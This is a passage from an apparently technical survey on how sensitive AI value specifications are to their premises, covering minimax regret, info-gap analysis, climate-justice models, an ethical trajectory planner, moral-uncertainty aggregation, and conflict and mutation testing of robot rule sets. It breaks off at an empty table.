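In all eight cases, though, the action is good on average. Suppose a critic points out that it might be harmful on average, and the tester adds the same four combinations of p and c with m = −0.5. If the human makes no mistakes and asking carries no penalty, asking is worth 0.198 and acting loses 0.5, so the regret of acting is 0.698. The worst regret of asking is still 0.250, so asking now has the smaller worst regret. The result therefore depends on which cases the tester includes, even though the original eight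 haven't changed and nobody has assigned any probabilities.

Minimax regret therefore moves the problem of indefensible weights to the choice of which cases to list, since a listed case counts fully and any other case is ignored. The tester should report the recommendations for both the narrow set and the wide one, and say who believes the extra cases are possible.

With all twelve cases on the list, the three rules give three different answers:

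| Rule | Act at once | Ask | Switch off | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin: worst value | −0.5 | −0.081 | 0 | Switch off |
| Minimax regret: worst regret | 0.698 | 0.250 | 1.083 | Ask |
| Satisficing: cases worth at least 0.45 | 8 | 7 | 0 | Act at once |

Satisficing can give any of the three answers, depending on the minimum. If the minimum is 0.55, asking meets it in six cases and acting in only four. If it is 0, switching off meets it in all twelve. Satisficing is therefore a good rule when the minimum comes from outside the analysis, such as from a legal requirement, but a poor one when the tester can choose the minimum after seeing the table.

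### Info-gap analysis

Info-gap analysis is a form of satisficing that starts from a best guess and measures how wrong the guess can be before the result becomes unacceptable. Let ũ be the best guess, r the minimum acceptable value, and U(α, ũ) the set of all premises within a distance α of the guess. The robustness of a decision q is

α̂(q, r) = the largest α for which the worst value of q in U(α, ũ) is at least r

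In the off-switch game, suppose m, p and c can each be wrong by up to the same percentage. The table shows how large that percentage can be when s = 1 and the best guess for c is 0.05.

| Best guess | Minimum value r | Act at once | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0.5, p = 0.1 | 0.4 | 20% | 35% |
| m = 0.5, p = 0.25 | 0.4 | 20% | 4% |
| m = 1, p = 0.1 | 0.8 | 20% | 13% |
| m = 1, p = 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% | 91% |

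Asking is more robust in the first row, but a different guess about the human's error rate reverses the ranking in the second. The last two rows use the same best guess, and changing only the minimum value also reverses the ranking.

Sniedovich mainly objects that the method searches only around a guess, which is probably poor under severe uncertainty. He proves that the robustness score stays the same however large the full range of possibilities is, as long as the range extends at least slightly beyond the point where the search stops. In the first row, the score for asking depends only on values of m between about 0.32 and 0.68, so evidence that m could be −0.5 wouldn't change it. In his example, an investor splits money between two assets. With guesses of 16 and 14 for their future values, the method puts 60% in the first and gives a robustness of 7.2. With guesses of 20 and 20, it splits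 the money equally and gives 14.1. If the investor has no good reason to prefer one pair of guesses, neither score is much of a guide to how safe the investment is. *Fooled by Local Robustness* (Sniedovich, 2012) makes a similar complaint about using any "radius of stability" as protection against severe uncertainty.

Ben-Haim (2010), who developed info-gap analysis, replies that it isn't local, because the sets around the guess keep growing, usually without limit. He says the method doesn't assume that the guess is right, since its purpose is to find how wrong the guess can be. He also cites theorems showing that, under particular conditions, a change that makes a decision more robust also makes it more likely to succeed. But he accepts that a different best guess will usually change the decision.

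Sniedovich and Ben-Haim disagree about whether info-gap is distinct from maximin. Sniedovich proves that it is a special case of maximin, in which the payoff is α, the size of the uncertainty set, if the decision meets the minimum requirement throughout that set, and zero otherwise. Ben-Haim agrees that maximin can always describe an info-gap choice after the fact. But he argues that using maximin requires knowing how large the uncertainty is, while using info-gap requires knowing what result is acceptable, and that the two methods can lead to different choices.

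Sniedovich seems to have the stronger argument in the first dispute. The sets may grow without limit in principle, but the calculation stops at the first failure, and nothing beyond that point affects the score. The same is true of every margin. A tester can keep the method and reduce the problem by repeating it from several guesses that are far apart, including one that a critic of the specification would choose. In practice, the method's results may differ only modestly from those of RDM. Kwakkel and colleagues cite a comparison by Hall and others in which the two methods reached fairly similar results.

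### Minimax regret for uncertain rewards

The closest precedent for all this in AI comes from research on planning with a reward function that nobody has fully specified. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, start from the observation that people find it very hard to turn their preferences into exact numbers. They replace the single reward function with a set R of feasible ones. The limits of the set can come from an expert's bounds, from answers to questions, or from observed behaviour. The maximum regret of a policy f is then

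MR(f) = the maximum, over all r in R, of (best possible value under r − value of f under r)

The minimax-regret policy makes the maximum regret as small as possible. If that maximum is δ, no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than δ, whichever reward function in R is right. Choosing the policy with the best average value over R doesn't guarantee this. Maximin guarantees a minimum value, but Regan and Boutilier find it too conservative, because it can reject a policy for doing badly under a reward function that makes every policy do badly.

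Listing every reward function in R is impossible, so they treat the problem as a game against an adversary:

1. Find the policy with the smallest maximum regret on a short list of reward functions.
2. Find the reward function in R that gives this policy the most regret.
3. If that regret is higher than the one found in step 1, add the reward function to the list and start again. Otherwise stop.

Suppose the delivery robot's penalty per near miss is somewhere between 0.5 and 2.5 points. If the list contains only 0.5, the robot takes the fast route every day. The adversary then adds 2.5 to the list, because the slow route is better by 1 point a day under that penalty. With both penalties on the list, the best policy is to take the fast route on 75% of days and the slow route on 25%. Its regret is 0.75 points a day under either penalty, and no penalty in between gives a higher regret, so the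 search stops. Maximin would choose the slow route every day, which loses 3 points a day compared with the fast route if the right penalty is 0.5.

Step 2 takes most of the computation because the exact version needs a yes-or-no variable for every action in every state. Regan and Boutilier therefore also use an approximation, which may understate the regret.

They then use the regret to decide what to ask the user. A bound query asks "Is this reward at least b?", so the user can answer yes or no without stating an exact value. For the delivery robot, asking whether the penalty is at least 2 removes all the regret at once, because the best route changes at 2. Asking about the midpoint of the range, 1.5, could leave a regret of 0.5. In their experiments, this kind of questioning produced near-optimal policies from very imprecise reward functions.

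This method makes good use of a limited number of questions when specifying values, but it has the usual problems of asking people about their values. A single mistaken answer can remove the right reward function from R, and the guarantee no longer covers it. Regan and Boutilier also point out that people may confuse the immediate reward of a state with its usefulness for reaching other good states, and their method doesn't correct for that.

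Oh and Kim later sped up one of the core steps, finding every policy that is optimal for some feasible reward, by orders of magnitude. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) allows both the costs and the workings of the world to be uncertain. It represents this uncertainty with a finite set of samples, which have to cover the possibilities but don't need probabilities. The paper also notes that the best policy generally has to randomise, as the delivery robot does. When the uncertainties are linked, the policy's choices may also have to depend on what has happened so far.

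Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, consider a developer who prepares a few policies in advance and picks one just before deployment, once the true model is known. The developer prepares only a few because approving or explaining a separate policy for every possible model might be impractical. They consider only policies that choose actions without randomness or memory of earlier states, and prove that finding the best set is NP-hard even when it contains a single policy. This means that no known method solves every such problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size. Their algorithm finds exact solutions by discarding groups of policies that cannot improve on the best solution found so far.

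Across their test problems, adding a second policy always reduced regret the most, often almost to zero. The off-switch game shows the same pattern. Over the twelve cases, the best single rule has a worst regret of 0.250. If the designer can prepare two rules, acting and asking, and choose between them once the case is known, the worst regret falls to 0.081.

Preparing two policies works well for facts that someone will discover before launch, such as how often a particular user makes mistakes. Disagreements about values are rarely settled by then. In those cases, two policies help only if somebody has the authority to choose between them, such as a hospital that picks one of two approved settings for its own patients.

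### Sampling values as well as worlds

*Admissibility Alignment* proposes MAP-AI, a framework for evaluating AI systems across many value specifications by simulating a policy many times. Each run draws a possible world from a scenario generator and a set of value parameters from a probability distribution. The evaluator then estimates the average utility, the probability of breaking a constraint, and the average loss in the worst few percent of runs. A policy is admissible if that probability and that loss are below limits an institution sets, and the best admissible policy is the one with the highest average utility.

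Parts of the proposal are sensible. It treats every result as conditional on the declared scenarios, values and limits. It also separates the search for failures from estimates of how common they are, so testers can't present the failure rate in their search as the rate in the world.

The proposal's one numerical example, however, holds the values fixed and varies only the world. A system runs for 20 steps, with a 2% chance at each step of entering a bad state that it can't leave. Before then, an aggressive policy earns 1.2 points per step and a cautious one earns 1. Both lose 2 points per step in the bad state, and the aggressive policy loses another 10 on entering it. A run breaks the constraint if its total is −40 or lower. The average totals are close, at 8.75 for the aggressive policy and 8.87 for the cautious one, but the aggressive policy breaks the constraint in 7.8% of runs and the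 cautious one in 2.0%.

This example shows that similar averages can hide different risks. The cautious policy also has the higher average, so the example doesn't show the new test changing a decision. The paper describes a case where the test does change one, but gives no numbers for it.

A deeper problem arises when the assumption being varied is a value. In the same example, the 10-point loss on entry is a judgement about how bad a catastrophe is, and the aggressive policy would have the higher average if the loss were below about 9.8. If half of the people affected put the loss at 5 and the other half at 15, the aggressive policy is better by about 1.6 points by the first group's standards and worse by about 1.7 by the second's. Sampling the two views equally makes the policies look almost tied, even though each group clearly prefers a different one.

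The constraint doesn't settle the matter either, because it depends on the same total. The aggressive policy breaks it in about 4% of runs by the first group's count and 10% by the second's, so a 5% limit would allow the policy only under the first group's count. A constraint on a physical event, such as an injury, would at least mean the same thing to both groups.

A distribution over values makes sense when it describes one person's uncertainty, or when the people concerned have agreed on how much weight each view should get. Without such an agreement, a tester can keep the simulation and drop the distribution over values. The tester then runs the same worlds under each value specification, reports the results side by side, and looks first for a policy that is admissible under every specification. If there isn't one, the tester can use PRIM to find which worlds and values cause the conflict.

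## Swapping the ethical theory or the rule for adding up interests

People who agree on the facts, and on how well off each person will be, can still disagree about what to do because they combine people's interests differently. Suppose policy X gives two people 10 and 2 points of welfare, while policy Y gives them 6 and 5. Adding up their welfare favours X, 12 points to 11, but a rule that puts the worse-off person first favours Y. A specification that adds up welfare therefore contains an ethical premise, which a tester can swap just as they would swap a model of human error.

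A common alternative gives more weight to gains for people who have less:

W = Σ u^(1 − η) / (1 − η)

Here u is a person's welfare and η is the aversion to inequality. When η is 0, the formula adds up everyone's welfare, and when η is 1, it uses the logarithm of u. Y ranks above X once η exceeds about 0.34. At that value, one more unit of welfare counts about 1.7 times as much for a person who has 2 as for a person who has 10.

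Prioritarianism gives priority to the worse-off. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) uses a simpler formula for this, multiplying the expected welfare of the worse-off group by a number k greater than 1 before adding the other group's. Y then wins if k is above 1.33. A prioritarian therefore doesn't have to choose Y, and the tester needs to know how much priority the specification gives the worse-off.

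Maximin, applied here to people instead of scenarios, compares only the worst-off person under each option and favours Y by 5 to 2. A sufficiency rule is based on whether everyone has enough. If enough means 4, only Y passes. If it means 8, X is better by the number of people left short, one against two under Y, but Y is better by total shortfall, 5 points against 6 under X.

Some of these structural swaps can be made parametric. Adding up interests is the formula above with η = 0, and maximin is its limit as η grows without bound. Varying η between these extremes gives a margin of 0.34, whereas swapping one rule for the other would show only that the answer changes.

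That margin depends on where the welfare scale starts. If the tester places zero ten points lower, X gives 20 and 12, and Y gives 16 and 15. X's total is still one point higher, but the ranking now flips at exactly η = 1 instead of 0.34. A developer who reports a value of η without defining zero welfare has therefore stated only part of the assumption.

### Running every defensible combination

Statisticians use multiverse analysis to show how much a finding depends on choices such as which participants to exclude. They list the defensible options for each choice, run the analysis with every combination and report all the results. Applying the method to ethical premises adapts it from this statistical use.

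*Governing climate risks in the face of normative uncertainties* (Taebi, Kwakkel and Kermisch, 2020) describes four sources of ethical uncertainty that can help a tester write the list. Ethical theories may disagree, people may interpret or rank the same value differently, the same evidence may support different ethical conclusions, and moral norms may change over time.

In the example, suppose people also disagree about whether to count a future tenant, who would get 6 points under X and 3 under Y. With five rules, two zero points and two views of who counts, there are 20 runs:

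| Rule | Two people | Two people, lower zero | With tenant | With tenant, lower zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add up | X | X | X | X |
| η = 0.5 | Y | X | X | X |
| η = 2 | Y | Y | Y | X |
| Maximin | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Smallest total shortfall below 4 | Y | Y | Y | Y |

(The threshold of 4 moves with the zero point, so it stands for the same standard of living throughout.)

Y wins 12 of the 20 runs, but this doesn't mean Y has a 60% chance of being right, because the share depends on which rows are included. Without the last row, X and Y would win 8 runs each. The rows are more informative than the total. Someone who adds up interests can choose X, and someone who accepts maximin can choose Y, without settling either of the other questions. With η = 0.5, Y wins only if the tenant doesn't count and the higher zero is right.

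Deciding what counts as defensible is an ethical judgement. *How to build a campfire?* (2026), on energy modelling, argues that writing principles of justice into a model's logic doesn't sufficiently acknowledge the uncertainty in such judgements. It proposes exploring justice with participants by asking what an option's outcomes would imply for a particular concern. Participation alone wouldn't make the results just, since participants have interests and strategies too, but it could add a row that the developer hadn't thought of.

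### Climate models under rival theories of justice

Climate economics has the most complete precedent for this kind of test. Its integrated assessment models link the economy to the climate and search for the policy with the highest welfare, usually calculated in a utilitarian way.

In *Climate Justice Behind the Veil of Aggregation*, Reddel (2022) reran one such model, RICE, under utilitarian, prioritarian, egalitarian and sufficientarian principles. Each principle had two versions, one with aggregated objectives such as total welfare and one that added the welfare lost to climate damage as a separate objective. The choice between these versions affected the recommended policies more than the choice of principle did, so a test that swapped only the principles would have missed the more influential premise.

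A group at Delft University of Technology, where Reddel also worked, then built a model called JUSTICE so that researchers could swap its parts. The version that Biswas, Akoluk and colleagues (2023) describe in *Exploring the impact of modelling assumptions on distributive justice using JUSTICE* has two economic sub-models, two climate sub-models, three formulas for climate damage and four welfare functions. They compared three of the principles up to the year 2300:

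| Climate sub-model | Loss from damage as a separate objective? | Principle with the most warming |
|---|---|---|
| RICE | No | Egalitarian, at 12°C |
| FAIR | No | Utilitarian, with all three at 4°C or more |
| RICE | Yes | Utilitarian |

The first row's result, in which caring about equality heats the planet by 12 degrees, depends on the climate model. It reverses under FAIR, which the researchers consider more realistic. When an ethical swap is tested on only one model of the world, the result can reflect that model more than the ethics.

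Later versions of JUSTICE put the principles into one general formula. In slides for *Normatively Robust Mitigation Policy to Equitably Distribute the Remaining Carbon Budget* (2025), Biswas, Zatarain Salazar and Kwakkel list its seven ethical parameters:

- aversion to risk
- priority for the worse-off
- the discount rate on future welfare
- how quickly extra consumption loses value
- strictness about equality
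- a minimum level of consumption
- a cap on emissions

The principles lead to different policies. The prioritarian version cuts emissions faster than the utilitarian one and moves more of the burden to rich regions. The egalitarian version also makes rapid cuts but spreads them more evenly. The sufficientarian version, which sets its minimum at the poverty line of $1.25 a day, delays rapid cuts and results in the highest temperature at the end of the century.

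JUSTICE discounts future welfare in its utilitarian and sufficientarian versions, but apparently not in the other two. If so, replacing the utilitarian version with the prioritarian one changes two premises at once, and some of the faster cuts may come from giving future people more weight. A tester could separate the effects by running both versions with and without discounting.

*Normative Uncertainty Dominates Near-Term Mitigation Policy Decisions in Integrated Assessment Models* (Biswas, Zatarain Salazar and Kwakkel, 2026) found that ethical choices explained over 50% of the variance in how much an integrated assessment model recommends cutting emissions by 2050. Uncertainty about population and economic growth came second and became more influential towards the end of the century. Uncertainty about the climate's response came last.

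Like any share of variance, the 50% depends on the ranges the researchers chose. They report that the principle of justice determines which regions make the cuts, while the total size of the cuts depends on which policy someone picks from the Pareto-optimal set. (A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another.) Much of the ethical share may therefore come from the trade-off between welfare and temperature, and less from the dispute between utilitarians and prioritarians.

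*Decision-Making under Normative Uncertainty* (Zatarain Salazar, Biswas and Kwakkel, 2026) argues for modelling ethical and factual uncertainty separately, because this shows whether more evidence or more ethical deliberation could resolve a deadlock.

Fixing some of the ethical assumptions can narrow the disagreement. In the 2025 study, Biswas and colleagues first capped total emissions to keep warming below 2°C, then compared utilitarian and prioritarian ways of sharing what remained. They kept the policies with the smallest maximum regret and found that each principle divided the burden between regions in much the same way across socioeconomic scenarios. IIASA's *Fairness informs how the world cuts emissions* (2026) similarly reports that building fairness into climate models can inform decisions about who cuts fastest without changing the overall goal. A tester should record the total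 and its distribution as separate outcomes, since changing the ethical theory may reverse the result for one but not the other.

A version of JUSTICE that uses reinforcement learning is closer to AI practice. Biswas, Osika and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trained 12 agents, each representing a region of the world. Every year from 2015 to 2300, each agent chose how much to cut emissions and how much to save, in steps of 10%. All the agents received the same two rewards: world economic output and 1 divided by the temperature rise. The researchers sampled 100 ways of weighting these rewards, and measured inequality between regions separately.

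Even trying 100 weightings does not test the form of the rewards. The temperature reward is 1 divided by the rise in °C, so warming from 1°C to 2°C lowers it by 0.5, while warming from 3°C to 4°C lowers it by only 0.08. Each further degree therefore counts for less than the last, which many people would reject.

Maximizing a weighted sum also rules out some compromises. If three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives, no weighting makes the third best, but maximin does.

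Testers can also keep the policies fixed and change only the standard for judging them, which needs no new optimisation. *The effects of fair allocation principles on energy system model designs* (2024) did this with 696 designs for Europe's electricity system and six principles of justice, and found that the verdict on a design's fairness depended heavily on the principle. But this method compares only designs that have already been generated, so it might miss one that a new principle would rank higher.

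### The weights in a self-driving car

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, put several ethical principles into one cost function. Their planner generates many possible paths for the car. For each path, it calculates the risk to every road user by multiplying the probability of a collision by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. It rejects paths above a maximum acceptable risk unless there is no alternative, then picks the path with the lowest total cost for risk, comfort and travel time. The risk part is

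J = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

| Term | Principle | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| J_B | Minimise overall risk | Average risk to all road users |
| J_E | Treat people equally | Average difference in risk between pairs of road users |
| J_M | Protect the worst-off | The greatest possible harm to anyone, however unlikely, raised to a power γ |
| J_R | Responsibility | A reduction in how much the risk to a road user counts if that person created it |

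The paper's formulas contain two errors that an implementation would have to correct. The equation ends with J_B instead of J_R, which would cancel the first term. The definition of J_R also leaves out the division by the number of road users. Without that division, in a case with four road users, the first and last terms together would give a negative weight to a pedestrian who was 50% responsible, so those terms would reward the car for endangering that pedestrian. The text makes clear that the researchers intended the opposite.

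They ran the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios and compared it with a selfish planner that considered only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. They looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The ethical planner considerably reduced the risks to other people compared with the selfish one, especially for pedestrians and cyclists, while the risk to the car stayed about the same. But in the simulated accidents, the harm to other road users was similar under both planners. There were few accidents, so this is weak evidence either way.

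The simulations gave all the principles equal weight except responsibility, which was left out because the simulated road users didn't react to the car. The results therefore can't show whether cyclists would still benefit if the weights changed. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights and the maximum acceptable risk open, and suggest that society should settle them.

Equal weights don't give the principles equal influence either. Suppose a car can stay close to a cyclist or move towards oncoming traffic:

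| | Stay close | Move over |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to cyclist | 2% × 0.5 = 0.010 | 0.2% × 0.5 = 0.001 |
| Risk to passenger | 2% × 0.05 = 0.001 | 0.5% × 0.8 = 0.004 |
| J_B: average risk | 0.0055 | 0.0025 |
| J_E: difference in risk | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| J_M: greatest harm, with γ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Total with equal weights | 0.5145 | 0.8055 |

Moving over has less than half the average risk and a third of the inequality, but the car stays close to the cyclist. The third principle determines the decision because it ignores probability, which makes its numbers far larger. The power γ is meant to shrink them, but the decision would change only if γ exceeded about 21 or the principle's weight, w_M, fell below 3% of the other two weights. Since the planner's code is public, a tester could vary w_M and γ across the 2,000 scenarios and count how often the decision changes.

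### Combining theories adds premises

The planner mixes principles inside one specification. Philosophers have proposed more general ways to act when unsure which ethical theory is right. The best known is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means multiplying each theory's score for an option by the probability that the theory is correct (its credence), adding up the results, and choosing the option with the highest total. Another is to assign each theory votes in proportion to its credence and choose by vote.

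To try both on the first example, suppose a developer has 70% credence in adding up interests, which scores X at 12 and Y at 11, and 30% in maximin, which scores X at 2 and Y at 5.

| Method | Credence in adding up at which X wins | Choice at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness, scores as they stand | Above 75% | Y |
| Same, with average welfare in place of the total | Above 86% | Y |
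| Same, with each theory's scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | Above 50% | X |
| Same rescaling, with a third option Z = (3, 3) | Above 86% | Y |
| Majority vote | Above 50% | X |

The total and the average always rank options for the same two people in the same order, yet swapping them moves the point at which the recommendation flips by 11 percentage points. Rescaling makes the choice depend on which other options are included, though it looks fairer. Nobody would choose Z, since it is worse than Y for both people, but including it shrinks the rescaled gap between X and Y under the adding-up theory and flips the recommendation. Voting doesn't need a scale because it ignores how much is at stake.

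Population size can also change the result. If 1,000 pairs of people face the same choice, the totals differ by 1,000 points between the options, while the worst-off people's scores still differ by 3. X then wins on unscaled scores whenever the credence in adding up exceeds about 0.3%.

Ecoffet and Lehman brought these problems into reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2021). They trained agents on small versions of the trolley problem, in which an agent can sacrifice one person to save several. One of their methods, Nash voting, gives each theory a limited number of votes, and training determines when to use them. This removes the need for a common scale, but the agent can become insensitive to the stakes. If every theory uses all its votes on a single decision, putting more people on the track doesn't change the outcome of the vote. Their other method,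 variance voting, rescales each theory's preferences by how much they vary, so its results depend on that choice of scale.

A specification that combines ethical theories to handle moral uncertainty therefore still needs tests of its credences in those theories, of how it compares their scales and, if it rescales scores, of which options are on the list. Checking whether the theories agree is also useful, because none of these premises matters if they all recommend the same action.

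### Eckersley's case for uncertain objectives

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that no exchange rate between theories will solve the problem. The argument starts from proofs by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius that certain attractive principles about populations can't all be true. One of the simpler proofs can be run like this:

1. Start with a million people who all have an excellent life, at welfare 100.
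2. Raise them to 101 and add a vast number of people at welfare 1, whose lives are barely worth living. Benefiting everyone and adding worthwhile lives shouldn't make things worse.
3. Put everyone at 2 instead. If enough people were added, a principle of aversion to inequality says that this is at least as good as step 2.
4. Put everyone at 3. This is better than step 3, because everyone gains.

Step 4 must then be better than step 1. But under a fourth principle, some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population, however large, with lives barely worth living. If step 1 is that population, the four principles rank the populations in a cycle, and any function that gives each outcome a single score must violate at least one of them.

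Learning the function from human feedback doesn't help if the result is still a complete ranking. Eckersley accepts that a developer could drop one of the principles, as some philosophers do, but considers this irresponsible while people disagree so much about which one to drop. The alternative is an explicitly uncertain objective.

Eckersley proves how much uncertainty this takes. If the objective allows outcomes to be incomparable, at least two links in the cycle must be incomparable. If only one were, the other links would determine that comparison. If the objective instead assigns probabilities to complete rankings, at least one principle in a cycle of n links has at least a 1/n probability of being violated. Every complete ranking breaks at least one link, so the n probabilities add up to at least 1 and can't all be below 1/n. The cycle above has four links, so the minimum is 25%.

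A system with an uncertain objective still needs a rule for acting. Eckersley suggests one in which the system takes the option most likely to be best if its probability exceeds the runner-up's by more than some margin δ, and otherwise asks a human. If Y has a 60% chance of being better than X, it leads by 20 percentage points, so the system chooses Y when δ is 10 points and asks when δ is 30. δ is therefore another premise to vary, and when the system asks, the result also depends on the off-switch game's premises about the human's reliability.

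The theorems show that a complete ranking must violate a principle many people hold, but they don't show that an uncertain system is safer. Eckersley only conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't try to disempower others unless those others threaten a wide range of goals.

### Premises that nobody should vary

Some people will object to treating every ethical principle as an input to vary. People of all races count equally, and a table with a row in which they don't could make racism look like one reasonable option among several. Geisslinger and colleagues took a similar position when they excluded age and gender from their harm model.

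The objection applies to any method that averages or votes. Giving a repugnant view 5% of the credence gives it 5% of the votes, and with unscaled scores it could decide the outcome if it assigned enormous stakes to the choice. A multiverse analysis that reports a count of wins has the same problem. Developers should keep such views out of these calculations and record the excluded premises as fixed, with the reasons.

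Testing a different premise does not build it into the system, and the result can help protect the original principle. In the car example, suppose the car minimises average risk alone. It moves over for the cyclist as long as the cyclist's risk counts for more than a third as much as the passenger's. Nobody would propose giving cyclists so little weight, but a harm model that underestimated their injuries by more than two-thirds would have the same effect, and the developer might not notice. The test shows how large such an error can be before the car stops acting as equal treatment requires.

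The list of fixed premises should also be short, because moral certainties can change within the life of a system. Taebi and colleagues recount that after a disastrous flood in 1953, Dutch engineers put safety first and closed off bays and estuaries. Within about two decades, concern for wildlife and fishing had made the plan to close the Eastern Scheldt unacceptable, and the country built a more expensive barrier that stays open except when floods threaten.

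## Testing rule sets and written constitutions

A premise that nobody should vary, such as the equal standing of people of all races, often enters a specification as a flat rule with no weight. Some specifications consist entirely of such rules, and others are long documents in ordinary prose. Neither kind has a reward function, so a tester can't compute slopes or STARC distances, but can still change the text and check whether any decisions flip.

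### Searching for conflicts and gaps

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe a formal language for robots' rules, known as SLEEC after the norms in the title. A rule has the form "when this happens, do that within a time limit, unless something else is true". Here are three rules for a robot that helps a woman with mild impairments at home, with the third still missing its exception:

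1. When it is mealtime, tell her within 10 minutes, unless she is busy, in which case remind her later.
2. When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
3. When she is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes.

The robot can always obey all three. The full version of rule 3 respects her autonomy by adding "unless she does not agree, in which case do not call for 4 minutes". Now suppose she falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds 30 seconds later. Rule 2 requires a call within two and a half minutes of the fall, but the new exception forbids one until four minutes have passed. (The paper's text gives the ban as 3 minutes, which causes the same conflict.)

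A satisfiability solver can find such cases automatically. It searches for a situation that makes a set of logical statements true, or proves that none exists. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, turn five kinds of defect into searches over histories, or timed sequences of events:

| Defect | What the solver looks for | The rules are defective if |
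|---|---|---|
| Conflict in every case | A history that triggers the rule and breaks no rule | None exists |
| Conflict in some situations | A history that has broken no rule so far but cannot continue without breaking one | One exists |
| Redundancy | A history that breaks this rule and obeys all the others | None exists |
| Gap | A history that obeys every rule and includes a listed harm | One exists |
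| Over-restriction | A history that obeys every rule and includes something the robot must be able to do | None exists |

The search covers histories that nobody thought to test, but it finds gaps only for harms that someone has listed.

Rule 3 is also too restrictive. An unconscious woman can't agree to anything, so the robot isn't allowed to call for help when she needs it most. Calinescu and colleagues fix both problems by applying the exception only if she is responsive and shortening the ban to 1 minute.

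The repair still leaves a conflict. Suppose the alarm sounds, and the robot has not yet called when she falls 90 seconds later and refuses help. The robot must then call within 30 seconds but may not call for a minute. Calling as soon as the alarm sounds would avoid this, but rule 2 allows the robot to wait. Exempting fires from the ban on calling would remove the conflict. Calinescu and colleagues give the smoke alarm priority in their account of the software that enforces the rules, but the rules should also state that priority so that reviewers can see it.

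Conflicts can also appear when circumstances change partway through a task. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a patient whose new consent settings take effect while a system is tracking the patient's vital signs outdoors. The new settings require the tracking to stop, but the monitoring goal requires it to continue, so the controller cannot satisfy both.

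Such defects seem to be common. In nine case studies, eight people, including ethicists, lawyers and engineers, wrote 233 rules. Feng and colleagues report 62 defects in these rules, while *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) reports 40 in what appears to be the same set. These counts amount to about one defect for every four to six rules.

Translating a rule into logic adds an assumption about how its exceptions combine. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) notes that earlier work translated "A unless B" as "A or B, or both", which causes inconsistencies when there are several exceptions. For example, suppose a robot should open a woman's curtains unless she is undressed or asleep. If an engineer writes this as a single formula, either exception allows the robot to leave the curtains closed. If the engineer writes a separate rule for each exception, the robot must obey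 both rules, so it can leave the curtains closed only when she is both undressed and asleep. It would then open them when she is undressed but awake.

### Mutation testing

Software engineers use mutation testing to check whether their tests catch mistakes. They make a small change to a program, such as replacing "and" with "or", and rerun the tests. If no result changes, the tests could not have caught that mistake. A tester can adapt this method to ethical rules by altering one rule at a time and checking whether any verdict changes.

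Suppose the care robot's developer tests three cases: the woman falls and agrees to a call, she falls and refuses while fully awake, and the smoke alarm sounds. The table shows the robot's first response under the repaired rules and four altered versions, with changed responses in bold.

| Change to rule 3 | Falls, agrees | Falls, refuses | Smoke alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Call | Don't call | Call |
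| Delete the exception | Call | **Call** | Call |
| "Does not agree **or** is responsive" | **Don't call** | Don't call | Call |
| Delete "and is responsive" | Call | Don't call | Call |
| Ban calls for 4 minutes, not 1 | Call | Don't call | Call |

The last two changes bring back the two defects that Calinescu and colleagues repaired, but they don't change any verdicts. To catch these defects, the developer needs two more test cases: one in which the person is unconscious, and one in which the smoke alarm sounds 30 seconds after she refuses help.

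When a change to the rules alters no verdict, a solver can look for any situation in which the old and new rules differ. Either it finds one, which gives the developer a new test case, or none exists and the altered words had no effect. Feng and colleagues give an example in which one rule requires a robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request. Two others require it to signal at once and then open them within 20 minutes, so deleting the 30-minute rule changes nothing. If the 20-minute limit became 40, the 30-minute rule would matter again. The redundancy has a margin of 10 minutes, because the 20-minute limit can rise to 30 before the 30-minute rule makes a difference.

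A good set of test cases also includes some whose verdicts should stay the same. Ji (2026), in *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?*, trained small text models to choose between two workshops. Each model added up the people a workshop would help, plus a bonus of about 12 if the organisers had promised to run it. Ji lowered the bonus to 2.5, so that the models should break a promise only when the other workshop would help at least three more people. In those cases, the models chose the workshop that helped more people every time. When the gap was one or two people, they kept the promise in 92% of cases, as they had before the edit.

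Ji also tried a cruder edit that made the models choose whichever workshop helped more people. These models also scored 100% on the large gaps, but they broke every promise when the gap was small, so a test with only large gaps would not have distinguished the two edits. Because the models had an explicit formula for Ji to edit, the experiment is better evidence for the test design than for how a large language model would respond.

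### How close a run came to breaking a rule

A verdict of "obeyed" doesn't show how narrow the escape was. Engineers who test control systems often write requirements in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "within 60 seconds". They can then calculate a robustness score for each run, which is positive if the run obeyed the rule and negative if it broke it:

- "Always at least c" scores the smallest value of (measurement − c) during the run.
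- "At some point at most c" scores the largest value of (c − measurement).
- "A and B" takes the lower of the two scores, and "A or B" takes the higher.
- "Not A" reverses the sign.

Suppose that after a fall the robot must always stay at least 0.5 metres from the woman and must come within 2 metres of her in the first 60 seconds. These are three runs, with distances in metres:

| Distance at 0, 20, 40 and 60 seconds | "Always at least 0.5" | "At some point at most 2" | Score |
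|---|---|---|---|
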